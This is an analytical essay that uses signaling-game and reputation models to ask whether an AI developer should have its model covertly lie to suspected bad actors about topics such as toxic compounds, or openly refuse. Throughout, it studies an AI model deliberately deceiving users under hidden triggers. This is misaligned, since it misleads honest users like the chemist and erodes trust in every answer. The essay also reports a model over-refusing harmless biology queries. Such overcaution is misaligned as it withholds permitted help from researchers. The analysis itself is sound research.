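The specialist and the poisoner can both check the answers they get. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a receiver with a lie detector that sounds an alarm at most lies and at some honest messages. Attackers have tools of this kind, which recognise the virtual machines that often host honeypots. For an AI's answers, the detector might be a handbook or a second model. Suppose a check rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Before the check, an answer to the specialist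 is 85.5% likely to be right. If it passes, that rises to 96%, so she can use it. About 80% of the answers she receives will pass. The poisoner's answers are so unlikely to be right beforehand that one that passes is still only 32% likely to be right. He needs three independent checks to be more than 90% sure of an answer, and only about 8% of his answers will pass all three.

So checking does more for the honest specialist than for the poisoner, provided that she knows she needs to do it.

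Pawlick and colleagues find that whether the prospect of a check keeps the sender honest depends on the detector. Detectors that favour catching lies over avoiding false alarms encourage more honesty, but in some of the paper's numerical examples the deceiver benefits from a highly accurate detector. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* covers communication games in which the receiver has outside information, and senders reveal more in some of these settings and less in others. A handbook protects a chemist when she checks the AI's answer against it, but having one may not make the AI any more truthful.

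Defenders of lying therefore have a reasonable reply to the babbling argument. Even a bad actor who believes nothing the AI says has to spend time checking, risk drawing attention while he does, and proceed with less confidence. Experimenters have looked for effects like these by telling intruders that a network contains decoys.

Some evidence also suggests that wrong advice can hold people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines transcripts from a 2025 study in which laboratory novices had help from AI models. The models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The paper therefore suggests that the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. These errors were unintentional, and the case for deliberate ones is weaker to the extent that a warned bad actor would check more carefully. But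 the same analysis shows that advice had become more accurate by 2026. As unintentional errors disappear, any protection they gave disappears too, and a developer might be tempted to introduce deliberate ones.

### Refusing openly instead

If the AI instead openly refuses the same flagged requests, every answer it gives is sincere and has a credibility of 95%. The table compares the two policies for users who gain 1 from acting on a right answer and lose 9 from acting on a wrong one. A zero means the user ignores the answers.

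| User | Share of questions flagged | Average value of asking if the AI lies | Average value of asking if the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average honest user | 1% | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| Honest specialist | 10% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bad actor | 90% | 0 | 0.05 |

An AI that answered every question honestly would be worth 0.50 per question to the specialist. If the AI refuses some questions, she loses only those answers, which account for a tenth of that value. If its policy is to lie on those questions instead, its other answers become worthless to her too, and she loses the full 0.50.

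The last row contains the best argument for lying. If the AI refuses, a tenth of the bad actors' questions still get past the trigger, and the poisoner knows when one has. If he could keep trying with new wording or new accounts, and each try had an independent 10% chance, he would have a 65% chance of a real answer within ten tries and a 90% chance within 22. Lying spoils even the real answers, because he can't tell them from the false ones.

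Repeating a question also helps a bad actor detect lies. If he gets nine replies of six hours and one of six days, and knows the AI lies only to make compounds seem short-lived, he will believe the reply of six days. To prevent this, the AI would have to lie in both directions or recognise him each time he came back, but a developer that can recognise him could close his account instead.

Badly designed refusals can give away information. If the AI refused suspected bad actors only when the compound lasts, they could infer from a refusal that it lasts. The decision to refuse therefore has to depend on the question and the user, not on the answer.

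Open refusal also makes mistakes easier to see, an advantage the table leaves out. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model blocked almost all biology queries at launch, that users complained when harmless requests set off the safeguards, and that the over-blocking became a running joke. Anthropic then made its 85% cut. SecureBio could measure refusals of harmless prompts because a refusal is easy to recognise. A chemist who is falsely told "six hours" doesn't know she has reason to complain, and an outside tester would need to know the right answer to every question. The developer would have to find its false positives largely by itself, so f would probably stay higher under a policy of lying than under one of refusal.

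### One answer for two audiences

The t and f model takes the policy as given. Whether a developer would want to follow that policy depends on how much it cares about each group. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies an adviser who knows which of two things is true and speaks to two listeners, either privately to each or publicly to both. Each listener then chooses between two actions. The adviser's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners.

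In private, the adviser can be honest with a listener only if it never does better by misleading that listener. In public, it can be honest if it never does better overall by misleading both listeners. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that would always tell a potential rival that its market is poor, whatever the truth, but has reason to be honest with investors. If investors matter more to the firm, the rival can learn something from its public statements, which Farrell and Gibbons call *one-sided discipline*. If the rival matters more, investors can no longer believe the firm's public statements either, which they call *subversion*.

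An AI that cannot tell users apart has to give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. If the compound breaks down quickly, the developer is happy for everyone to know. If it lasts, each chemist who learns this does some good and each poisoner who learns it does some harm. With 99 honest users for every bad actor, the developer prefers the truth as long as one informed poisoner does less than 99 times as much harm as one informed chemist does good. In that case the AI tells the truth, and even the poisoner can believe it. If the ratio of harm to good is above 99, the AI would say "six hours" about every compound, so the chemist should ignore it. For a compound that could kill a family, the ratio is surely far above 99.

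A trigger turns part of this public conversation into private ones. In the example with 10,000 questions, the AI leaves 9,801 honest questions and 10 from bad actors unflagged, a ratio of about 980 to one. It flags 99 honest questions and 90 from bad actors, a ratio of 1.1 to one. When the harm is between 1.1 and 980 times the good, the developer prefers to tell the truth to people it doesn't suspect and lie to those it does. It would then be practicing conditional deception without having adopted it as a policy. The trigger also lets most chemists get true answers on subjects where the harm is up to 980 times the good, rather than 99 times, but chemists whom the AI wrongly suspects lose some true answers they would have had without it.

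Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender with reason to be honest to each audience in private also has reason to be honest to both in public. This result depends on there being only two possible truths. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) shows that with three possible types of sender, each audience may be able to believe the sender in private although neither can in public. Questions to an AI usually have many possible answers, so Farrell and Gibbons's result may not carry over.

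The model also has a case in which the sender prefers to say nothing, even though both listeners would believe an honest statement. A boss knows which of two candidates will get a promotion and wants to keep both. If each would stay rather than risk missing the promotion, the boss does best by not telling them. Refusal can suit a developer for the same reason. If a chemist who gets no answer stores her rinse water for the full ten days, and a poisoner who gets no answer gives up on the compound, the chemist loses some storage space and the developer gets most of what it wanted from both of them.

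### How both sides adapt

Both t and f change once people know about the trigger. Bad actors then have a reason to write like honest specialists, and Constantin reports that Anthropic says they already disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research.

Suppose half of the bad actors learn to imitate specialists so well that the AI flags them only as often as it flags specialists, 10% of the time. The overall catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, and the share of lies that reach honest users rises from 52% to 66%. The AI can't tell the imitators from the specialists, so credibility is 85.5% for both. A chemist has a great deal to lose if a wrong answer leads her to release toxic water, while a poisoner whose attempt fails may lose only some time. If the chemist needs 90% credibility and the poisoner needs 70%, she stops using the answers and he continues. Making the trigger more sensitive doesn't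 help, because any change that catches more imitators also catches more specialists.

Honest users also adapt, and can explain themselves at length. Anyone can make up an explanation, so giving one soon proves little, but leaving it out may start to look odd. This hurts honest users who don't know what they are supposed to say.

Users can also stop asking, or ask elsewhere. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's frustration with Claude models that refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that one of them freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. The researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, then asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples, in a comparison that cost $4.59 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, which anyone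 can download and run, all answered, and Quick scored the best answers from two of them at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

Quick and his colleague were dealing with an open refusal. Researchers who heard that a model sometimes lied about biology might avoid using it for the whole subject, including the many questions it would have answered truthfully.

These departures make matters worse for the specialists who stay, because they raise the share of questions that come from bad actors. If specialists send 990 questions about toxic compounds and bad actors send 10, 1% of the questions come from bad actors. If half of the specialists leave, that share rises to about 2%. A developer that relies on this share has reason to make its trigger more sensitive, which raises f and drives away more specialists. Nobody has measured how far this cycle would go, and a large drop in f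 could reverse it.

### When vetting separates the two groups

Verified accounts separate honest users from bad actors only if honest users find the check worth completing and bad actors do not. The economist Michael Spence's model of education relies on the same kind of condition. Employers can use a qualification to identify able workers, even if it teaches nothing, provided that able workers find it easier to earn than others do.

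The half of the condition that concerns honest users is easy to meet. Suppose a specialist asks 200 questions a year with the stakes used in the table. If the AI refuses a tenth of her questions, full access is worth an extra 0.05 per question, or 10 a year. If the AI lies in those cases and she has stopped using it, access is worth 100 a year. Either gain may well justify an afternoon of paperwork. The gain is ten times as large under the lying policy mainly because that policy leaves unvetted specialists so much worse off.

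Deterring bad actors is harder. A poisoner may need only one answer and want it enough to pay a high fee, so a fee would not separate him from an honest chemist and might even keep out the chemist instead. The check has to be a burden specifically for people with bad intentions. Requiring a real name comes close, because it hardly burdens the chemist but leaves a record connecting the poisoner to his question. Having an institution vouch for the user works in a similar way, until forged letters or stolen accounts become easy to get.

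A scheme of this kind now operates in computer security. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, since the skills used to find and fix a flaw can also help someone exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access in October, with less blocking for security professionals who apply and qualify. Everyone else is openly blocked rather than given a false answer, so applicants know what they are missing. SecureBio assumes a similar arrangement for biology in its test, with a middle tier of topics that it thinks should be open only to verified researchers.

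A qualified scientist can still have bad intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Such people would pass a check of scientific credentials as easily as the chemist would. To tell them apart from her, a programme would also have to look at what they do with their access.

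Vetting some users also gives the AI more reason to deceive honest people who aren't vetted, such as a student with no institution to vouch for her. In the earlier example, specialists send 990 questions and bad actors send 10. Suppose vetted accounts send 792 of the specialists' questions and one of the bad actors'. Bad actors then send 9 of the remaining 207 questions, or just over 4%, up from 1%. The ratio of harm to good above which the developer would prefer to deceive everyone in the unvetted group falls from 99 to 22.

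## Models of when a published limit on lying is believed

Honest users whose questions don't trigger lies still depend on a promise about where the AI will not lie. In the earlier example of 20 lies in 1,000 answers, every answer has a credibility of 93% if users don't know where the lies are. If the developer confines the lies to the 100 answers about toxic compounds, and users believe this, credibility is 76% for those answers and 95% for the rest.

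The stated limit helps users who need to be 94% sure, because without it they could not rely on any of the 1,000 answers. It also helps users who need to be 90% sure. Without the limit, they would have relied on every answer, because each would have seemed 93% likely to be right. Now they drop the 100 answers about toxic compounds, which are only 76% likely to be right. These users lose 9 when they act on a wrong answer and gain 1 when they act on a right one, so they would lose 1.4 on average by acting on each answer they drop.

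All this assumes that users believe the limit. Let *k* be the probability that the developer follows its published rule. If it doesn't, any answer may be a lie, at a rate *e*. For a question outside the trigger:

credibility = a(1 − (1 − k)e)

With a at 95%, k at 90% and e at 5%, credibility is 0.95 × 0.995, or 94.5%. Moderate doubt therefore lowers credibility for the person with the tax form by about half a percentage point. Suppose a journalist then proves that the AI deliberately lied to someone about a tax form. If that settles the question, k falls to zero and credibility falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Before the story, a user could sensibly act on an answer even if the harm from a wrong answer would be 17 times the benefit of a right one. Afterwards, the harm could be at most about nine times the benefit. Users of Claude Fable 5 had to make a broadly similar revision in June 2026,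 when its hidden limits became a public issue.

The story may also change e, which until then was only a guess about how a rule-breaking developer would behave.

| Chance that the developer follows its rule | Credibility if a rule-breaker lies in 5% of answers | Credibility if a rule-breaker lies in 30% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 94.5% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 80.8% |
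| 0% | 90.3% | 66.5% |

A developer can therefore keep answers outside the trigger credible either by persuading users that it follows its rule or by making widespread lying so easy to catch that even a distrusted developer would not try it.

### A rule that holds only some of the time

The formula treats e as fixed, but a developer that broke its rule would choose its lies to suit itself, and users would expect that. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model a sender of this sort. The sender publicly announces how a report will turn the facts into messages. With probability k, the report comes out as announced. Otherwise the sender looks at the truth and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver sees the message but can't tell which of these happened. At k = 1 this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of the prosecutor, and at k = 0 it is cheap talk.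 (The paper's own word for k is "credibility", which here means the chance that an answer is correct.)

In the paper's example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and 1 otherwise. It starts out 50% sure that the economy is good. The central bank issues the report, and k is the chance that the bank withstands the leader's pressure.

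If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a blurred report, which reads "good" for three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. The firm invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad". If k is only two-thirds, the blurred report no longer gets the firm to invest 2, because the firm knows that a bank controlled by the leader always says "good". The leader now does best by ordering a perfectly accurate report. The firm is then exactly 75% sure the economy is good after "good", so it invests 2, and it invests nothing after "bad".

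| Chance that the report comes out as announced | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Two-thirds | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Less than two-thirds | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Average investment drops abruptly from 1.33 to 1 just below two-thirds, because even a perfectly accurate official report can no longer make "good" convincing. The firm does best at exactly two-thirds, where the leader must be most open about bad news to get any good news believed.

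Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender and receiver have any conflict, a sudden drop like this occurs for some starting belief and some level of k. The two sides have no conflict only if a receiver who knew the truth would always do what the sender likes best. The drop rarely occurs at k = 1, so a fully trusted sender usually loses little from the first small doubt. The receiver's gain is less general. It occurs for some starting beliefs and levels of k in almost every version of the model where a fully trusted sender would sometimes blur its bad news. It need not occur if a fully trusted sender does best with messages that either reveal the truth or leave the receiver with the belief the sender likes best.

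The drop can be steep. With a binding rule, the prosecutor won convictions in 60 of 100 cases. Suppose he can override the investigation in some cases, and always says "guilty" when he does. As the share of overridden cases rises, he has to order a more honest investigation in the remaining cases to keep winning 60. At about 43%, that investigation has to be fully honest, and at 44% the judge acquits everybody.

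Unlike the prosecutor, an AI developer wants the chemist to know the truth. Lipnowski and colleagues mention work by Daehong Min that allows for senders whose wishes depend on the facts. In Crawford and Sobel's example of a biased adviser, both sides are better off when there is some chance that the adviser is bound to its rule than when there is none.

A developer that users only partly trust has to set a stricter limit on lying than one they fully trust. For example, a chemist might need 90% credibility and think that a developer that breaks its rule would lie in 30% of cases. If she is certain that the developer keeps its rule, it can announce a lying rate of up to 5% for questions like hers and keep her as a user. If she is 90% certain, it can announce at most 2.5%. If she is 80% certain, she leaves even if it announces that it will never lie to her.

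### Truth told for the sake of a later lie

Users mostly have to judge k from what the developer has done so far. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Only behaviour can show that person's reliability, so he or she benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and may later benefit from exploiting it. An enemy tells the truth for a time, as a friend always does, in order to be believed when it lies.

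Suppose the chemist asks nine minor questions and then one about releasing waste into a river. An enemy would gain 1 from a successful lie on any of the first nine and 50 from a lie on the last. Lying early would put the 50 at risk, so the enemy tells the truth nine times. A friend would have given the same nine answers, so they leave her as unsure as she was at the start. In a laboratory game of this kind, people used this tactic about a quarter of the time (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*). If the chemist is too wary to act on the tenth answer anyway, the enemy has no reason to wait and may lie sooner, so early true answers are then some evidence that she is dealing with a friend.

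Conditional deception produces the same kind of record even when there is no enemy. An AI that lies only about toxic compounds will never have lied about tax forms, and thousands of correct answers about tax don't show whether its next answer about a toxic compound will be true. The tax answers are evidence for the published limit only to the extent that a developer willing to break it would have had the AI lie about tax.

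People learn more about a developer when it keeps a promise they doubted. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) analyse a long-lived player who announces an action and then chooses whether to take it. When others don't act on the announcement, they must think it fairly likely that the player is an opportunist about to break its word. If the player then keeps its word, they have reason to think better of it. A developer gains most in this way by keeping a promise it had an obvious reason to break, for example by admitting an embarrassing failure on time.

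### Mistakes as cover

Unlike the journalist, who could prove a lie, the chemist usually finds only that an answer was wrong, and honest AIs are sometimes wrong too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is unreliable, with financial insiders and market gurus in mind. Because honest gurus also make wrong predictions, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

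The numbers for the AI show how good this cover is. Outside the trigger, an answer is wrong 5% of the time if the developer keeps its rule, and 9.75% of the time if it lies at a rate of 5%. If the chemist starts with k at 90% and finds one wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers k only to 82%:

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.0975) ≈ 0.82

Right answers change k even less, with the first raising it from 90% to 90.5%. If k started at 50% and the developer was honest, she would need to check about 140 answers, on average, before it reached 90%.

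As AIs become more accurate, developers would find it harder to pass lies off as mistakes. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time when sincere, a single wrong answer lowers k from 90% to 15%. Developers of very accurate models would therefore also lose more credibility from each honest mistake.

A proven lie may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty classifier that treated a tax question as chemistry. Suppose a scandal like the journalist's has a 2% chance of happening to a developer that means to keep its rule and a 40% chance of happening to one that doesn't. Then k falls from 90% to 31% instead of to zero, and credibility with e at 5% is 91.7%. How far users should forgive the developer depends on how often such faults happen, which the developer usually knows better than they do.

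Concern for reputation can also distort honest answers. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers a good adviser who wants the same outcome as the listener, and a bad one who always pushes for the same action. The listener can't tell them apart. Any advice the bad adviser tends to give makes the listener more suspicious, even when it turns out to be right. A good adviser who wants to be heard in future therefore has a reason to avoid giving such advice.

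Suppose users suspect that the AI might always say compounds break down quickly, to deter poisoners. They think there is a 90% chance that it is honest, that an honest AI is 95% accurate, and that half of all compounds break down quickly. By Morris's formula, the answer "it lasts" is then 95% likely to be right, while "it breaks down quickly" is only 87% likely to be. When the AI correctly finds that a compound is gone in six hours, an honest developer might prefer it to say "a day or two", because that looks less like the suspected lie. A chemist who gets that answer stores her rinse water for longer than she needs to, and she learns less from every "day or two" she hears.

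Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about its reputation, the first round of advice carries no information. Reputation concerns can also help the listener, because the bad adviser behaves better while it has a reputation to protect, and the listener may learn which kind of adviser she has. Any of these effects can be the largest.

### A reputation for lying at a stated rate

A developer that announces it will deceive users under certain conditions wants them to believe that it lies, but no more often than it has said. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) ask whether such a reputation can replace a legally binding rule for an institution that makes regular public announcements. They find that it can, in terms of what a very patient institution can gain, provided the public thinks the institution might be the type that follows such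 a rule mechanically.

Without that possibility, patience doesn't help. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, explains why with a repeated version of the prosecutor's problem. A new judge hears each case and can see every past report and whether it was true. The prosecutor would like to be known for reporting three in seven innocent defendants as guilty. To keep to that rate, he must be willing to report the other four as innocent, although he gains nothing in those cases. But if he is willing to do so each time the rule might call for it, he must do equally well by reporting every innocent defendant as innocent. That would win him only 30 convictions in 100 cases, so he can expect no more than that.

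Pei solves this by assuming that lying troubles the prosecutor's conscience and that nobody else knows how much. Even if every possible prosecutor would lie to a judge who believed him, those with weaker consciences can gain by imitating those with stronger ones. Only the prosecutor with the strongest possible conscience gains nothing, because there is nobody with a stronger one to imitate. As that strongest conscience approaches the point where a conviction would not be worth a lie, the best result each prosecutor can get approaches what he could get with a binding rule.

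The results change if some prosecutors would never find lying worthwhile. If the prosecutor can begin by declaring whether he is one of them, there is an equilibrium in which judges can believe him either way. If he can only make recommendations, the possibility of an extremely honest prosecutor can keep the others from doing as well as they would under a binding rule. Pei regards the main result as a proof of concept because it covers one special class of games.

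This suggests that a developer benefits from some uncertainty about its conscience, as long as users think it may be strong. But the judges in this model learn the truth after every case, while the chemist learns it only if she tests her water. A developer can't build a reputation for limiting its lies if nobody counts them.

Users also have to be willing to punish lying. The obvious threat is never to believe a caught liar again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that carrying out this threat hurts both sides, so both would rather make a fresh start. In their model, when the two sides can renegotiate like this, the listener can't get close to the best outcome that the threat would have secured. One possible compromise is that the adviser is not fully truthful and the listener, who knows this, acts as if she believed the adviser. The chemist with a 90%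 threshold is in much the same position after the journalist's story. At 90.25%, the AI is still just worth using, so her threat to leave isn't credible unless she has another AI to use.

### Listeners who never learn the truth

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that listeners may never learn whether a speaker is credible, even if they reason perfectly and receive an unlimited number of messages.

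In their model, a source gets a long series of clues about a yes-or-no question, each of them 75% reliable, and sends one message per clue. A good source passes on every clue, while a malevolent source reverses every one. If three-quarters of the messages say "yes", either the answer is yes and the source is good, or the answer is no and the source is malevolent. More messages confirm that proportion without showing which explanation is right. A source that only wants people to believe "yes" can produce a similar pattern by sending random messages, three-quarters of them "yes".

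Listeners' final beliefs then depend on their initial ones. Someone who was 90% sure that the source was good and had no view on the question ends up 90% sure that the answer is yes. Someone who trusted the source just as much but was 90% sure that the answer was no settles at 50%.

The chemist therefore learns nothing by repeatedly asking the AI whether it is being honest with her, since a dishonest AI would give the same replies. Repetition helped the poisoner in the earlier example only because the AI lied to him on only some of his tries.

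Cheng and Hsiaw also let listeners pay to find out the truth. This doesn't make sources more honest, because too few listeners choose to pay. A source's concern for its reputation can reduce doublespeak, though for some kinds of source it leaves only babbling.

### A detector that misses most lies

Under the right conditions, however, even a poor lie detector can make a source completely honest. In the earlier example, the over-cautious developer wants everyone to wait a day longer than necessary, and compounds last up to ten days. Without a detector, its AI could credibly tell the chemist only whether a compound lasted more or less than three days. Suppose the chemist now has an alarm that goes off for a share *p* of false claims and never for a true one.

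She believes every claim unless the alarm sounds. If it sounds after a claim of more than five days, she concludes that the compound breaks down at once and doesn't wait at all. If it sounds after a claim of five days or less, she waits the full ten. Telling the truth costs the developer 1, the square of its one-day bias. Adding a day costs it nothing if the lie gets through. But if the alarm sounds, she ends up at least five days away from the wait it wanted, which costs at least 25. A small chance of that is enough to make honesty the better choice. Checking every possible lie gives the exact condition for complete honesty, with the bias *b* in days:

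25p(1 − p) ≥ b²

The detector has to catch just over 4% of lies for a bias of one day and 20% for a bias of two days. Beyond two and a half days, no detection rate works with these responses.

A detector that catches too many lies can also give the AI a reason to lie. If it caught 99% of lies, the AI could claim that a nine-day compound lasts five days, set off the alarm on purpose and get the ten-day wait that the developer wanted. With a one-day bias, the AI no longer answers honestly once the detector catches more than about 96% of lies.

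The result depends mainly on two conditions. The alarm can miss lies, but it must never go off for an honest statement. If it did, every alarm would be false when the AI never lied, so the chemist should ignore them all, and the AI could start lying again. She would need to check each alarm with a real test and have a penalty ready for a confirmed lie, such as cancelling her subscription.

The developer and the user must also want nearly the same thing. The over-cautious developer fears being caught because the chemist might then wait for a length of time that neither of them wants. But if a poisoner catches the AI lying about how long a compound lasts, the developer is no worse off than if the AI had told him the truth. Better detectors could therefore keep an AI honest with chemists without making it any less likely to lie to poisoners.

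### Where to draw the line

Users can tell that a question about a tax form falls outside a topic trigger for toxic compounds, but they can't be sure that the AI doesn't suspect them. A suspicion trigger on its own therefore gives honest users no safe area, and false positives lower credibility on every topic. With k at 90%, e at 5% and the 1% false-positive rate used earlier, credibility is 93.7% for the average honest user and 86% for a specialist whom the AI suspects a tenth of the time. Under a topic trigger, credibility is 94.5% for everyone outside the topic.

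It is also easier to catch the developer breaking a topic rule than a suspicion rule. One deliberate lie about a tax form breaks a topic rule. Under a suspicion rule, the developer can always reply that the AI had suspected that user, much as the prosecutor can defend any single false report as one of his three in seven. Users then have little evidence for raising or lowering k.

A pure topic trigger has its own weakness because the poisoner can read the published rule too. If he and the chemist both know that the AI gives everyone false figures for toxic compounds, they both ignore the figures. The lies then fool only people who haven't heard of the rule, many of whom are honest.

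Requiring both conditions works better. If the AI may lie only about toxic compounds, and only to people it suspects, the person with the tax form is still fully protected by the topic limit. The chemist still gets true answers most of the time, and the poisoner can't be certain that his answer is false. The chemist is still the one harmed by the rule, because nearly all her questions are about toxic compounds.

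Credibility also depends on how clearly the topic is defined. "Toxic compounds", for example, might or might not include swimming-pool chlorine and weedkiller. Suppose a pool owner thinks there is a 10% chance that his question is covered, and that the AI lies to everyone whose question is. Credibility for him is 85.5%, although the developer may never have meant to deceive him. A vague definition gives users reason to doubt the answer to any borderline question. It also makes violations of the rule harder to show, since the developer can say that a disputed case was covered.

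A precise published limit also helps bad actors. They can ask about a closely related chemical just outside the limit and guess the rest, and they can learn from the list which compounds the developer takes seriously. A developer could publish a broad, precise limit and secretly lie about fewer things than it allows. For example, it could promise never to lie about anything except toxic compounds, while in fact lying about only five of them. Answers about the other toxic compounds would lose credibility even though the AI doesn't lie about them, but users asking about anything else would know that their questions fell outside the limit.

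### Outside audits

Users have to take more on trust when the trigger is secret, so an outside auditor is more valuable. The chemist needs many checks because she can't tell lies from mistakes, but an auditor who can read the AI's instructions and hidden reasoning often could. Suppose the auditor recognises every lie and examines 100 answers from outside the published line. A developer that lied in 5% of them would have only a 0.6% chance of passing, so a clean audit would raise k from 90% to 99.9%. The auditor could also confirm that the secret trigger falls within the published line without revealing it.

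The audit is much less likely to catch rare lies. A developer that lied once in 1,000 answers would pass nine times out of ten. Such lies would hardly matter if they were spread evenly across users, but they could all be told to a few people. The auditor would do better to check the answers that a dishonest developer would most want to falsify, such as those about its own products.

Users' own fact-checking may do little to keep a developer honest. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, listeners check too little to change the source's behaviour. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) finds that when checking is easier for the public, the public messages that best serve the sender become less informative. Other models suggest the opposite, so it is unclear whether easier fact-checking would make a developer more open.

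What the auditor publishes also matters. Pei describes work by Best and Quigley (2022) in which a sender can do as well as under a binding rule if a third party commits in advance to how it will record the sender's history and what receivers will see of it. Fudenberg and colleagues prove a result for listeners who see only whether a player kept its word. They also give an example in which listeners see everything the player has announced and done, and the player ends up worse off than with a binding commitment. A plain annual statement of whether the developer kept its rule might serve better than a mass of logs.

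### Statements marked as honest

A developer could also set loose limits on deception and mark certain statements as always true. The most detailed proposal of this kind concerns the reverse problem, in which people deceive AIs. Developers routinely put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave. An AI that knows this has good reason to doubt a real offer, such as payment for revealing that its goals differ from its developer's. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, proposes three policies that would let developers keep running these tests and still be believed when it matters.

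The first is never to deceive AIs about deals, whether by lying in a real negotiation or staging a fake one. The second is an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that a company uses only when everything it tells the AI is true. The company would train its models to recognise the string and distrust imitations. It would also filter the string out of what users type, so that nobody else could use it. The third is to compensate AIs that are harmed by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them.

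Finnveden wants a policy that AIs can work out from limited evidence, which favours simple rules. The string meets this aim better than the rule about deals, because the AI only has to notice whether the string is there. The rule about deals forbids fake scenarios "too similar" to real negotiations. Finnveden concedes that this is vague and reports trying more precise wordings without finding a good one.

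A mark on an AI's answers would tell the chemist which ones she could trust, but she would soon ask for it every time. If the AI marked every true answer, the poisoner would know that an unmarked "six hours" was a lie and would learn as much from it as from an open refusal. To keep its lies believable, the AI would have to withhold the mark from true answers about toxic compounds as well. Users would then see the same boundary as under a topic limit, though the mark would settle doubtful cases such as pool chlorine one by one. Finnveden's string avoids this problem because developers would need it only for occasional messages.

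Forgery is easier to prevent when the reader is a person than when it is an AI. Finnveden considers replacing the string with a cryptographic key, but knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools. The chemist's browser can check a digital signature instantly, which would stop another company's app from adding a false mark. The signature proves only who made a statement, and whether the statement is true still depends on k.

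The policy itself may be the most useful thing to mark. Redwood Research's proposal forbids deceiving AIs about which string is the real one, because otherwise the string would be useless. Similarly, an AI that is allowed to lie about compounds should never lie about when it is allowed to lie. If it could, its description of the limits would be as doubtful as any other answer.

Compensation also works surprisingly well here. The AI's answers were worth nothing to the specialist it lies to a tenth of the time. If the developer fully compensated her for every deliberate lie, they would be worth 0.45 per question, the same as under open refusal. Someone who wanted the information to poison people would be unlikely to claim the money. But the developer would have to admit which wrong answers were lies, and money would not undo the harm if the specialist had already emptied the tank into a river.

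## Laboratory games between advisers who may lie and people who decide

In the models above, listeners apply Bayes' rule without error. Economists have compared real behavior with this ideal by paying people to play the sender and the receiver.

*Punishing liars*, a study of how monitoring affects honesty, uses a typical version of the game. The experimenters pair strangers at random, one as the sender and the other as the receiver. Only the sender sees what each of several options would pay each player. The sender recommends one option as the best for the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chooses an option, and both players collect what it pays. The option that pays the receiver the most is not the one that pays the sender the most, so the sender has a reason to lie.

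A receiver who follows the sender's recommendation evidently finds it credible enough to act on. Her choice is stronger evidence of this than a questionnaire answer, because she loses money if she misjudges the sender, but it is a coarse measure. With two options and equal stakes, she follows the advice whenever she is more than 50% sure of it, so her choice doesn't show whether she is 51% or 99% sure.

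People's stated opinions of an adviser can also differ from how they use its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The experimenters assured everyone that the study involved no deception. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how they split the money.

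### How often people lie and how often others believe them

*Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) reports the best-known version of the game. The receiver chose between two options after the sender claimed that one would pay the receiver more. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When the receiver's loss rose to $10, 17% lied. When both amounts were $10, 52% lied. A selfish sender who expected the receiver to follow the message would have lied in every case.

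About 78% of receivers followed the message. In the third version, those who followed it were slightly more likely to get the worse option than the better one. They could not have known this because they saw neither the amounts nor how far the sender's interests differed from theirs. Gneezy's experiment therefore shows how much people trust a stranger by default, not how much they discount lying they know about.

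The share of true messages can also overstate how honest the senders were. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes "sophisticated deception", in which a sender tells the truth to mislead a receiver who is expected to do the opposite of what the message suggests.

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased adviser. Senders' messages revealed more about the truth than the model predicts even in its most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess of information among Taiwanese participants. According to the summary of this literature in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), people pass on less information as their interests diverge, as the model predicts.

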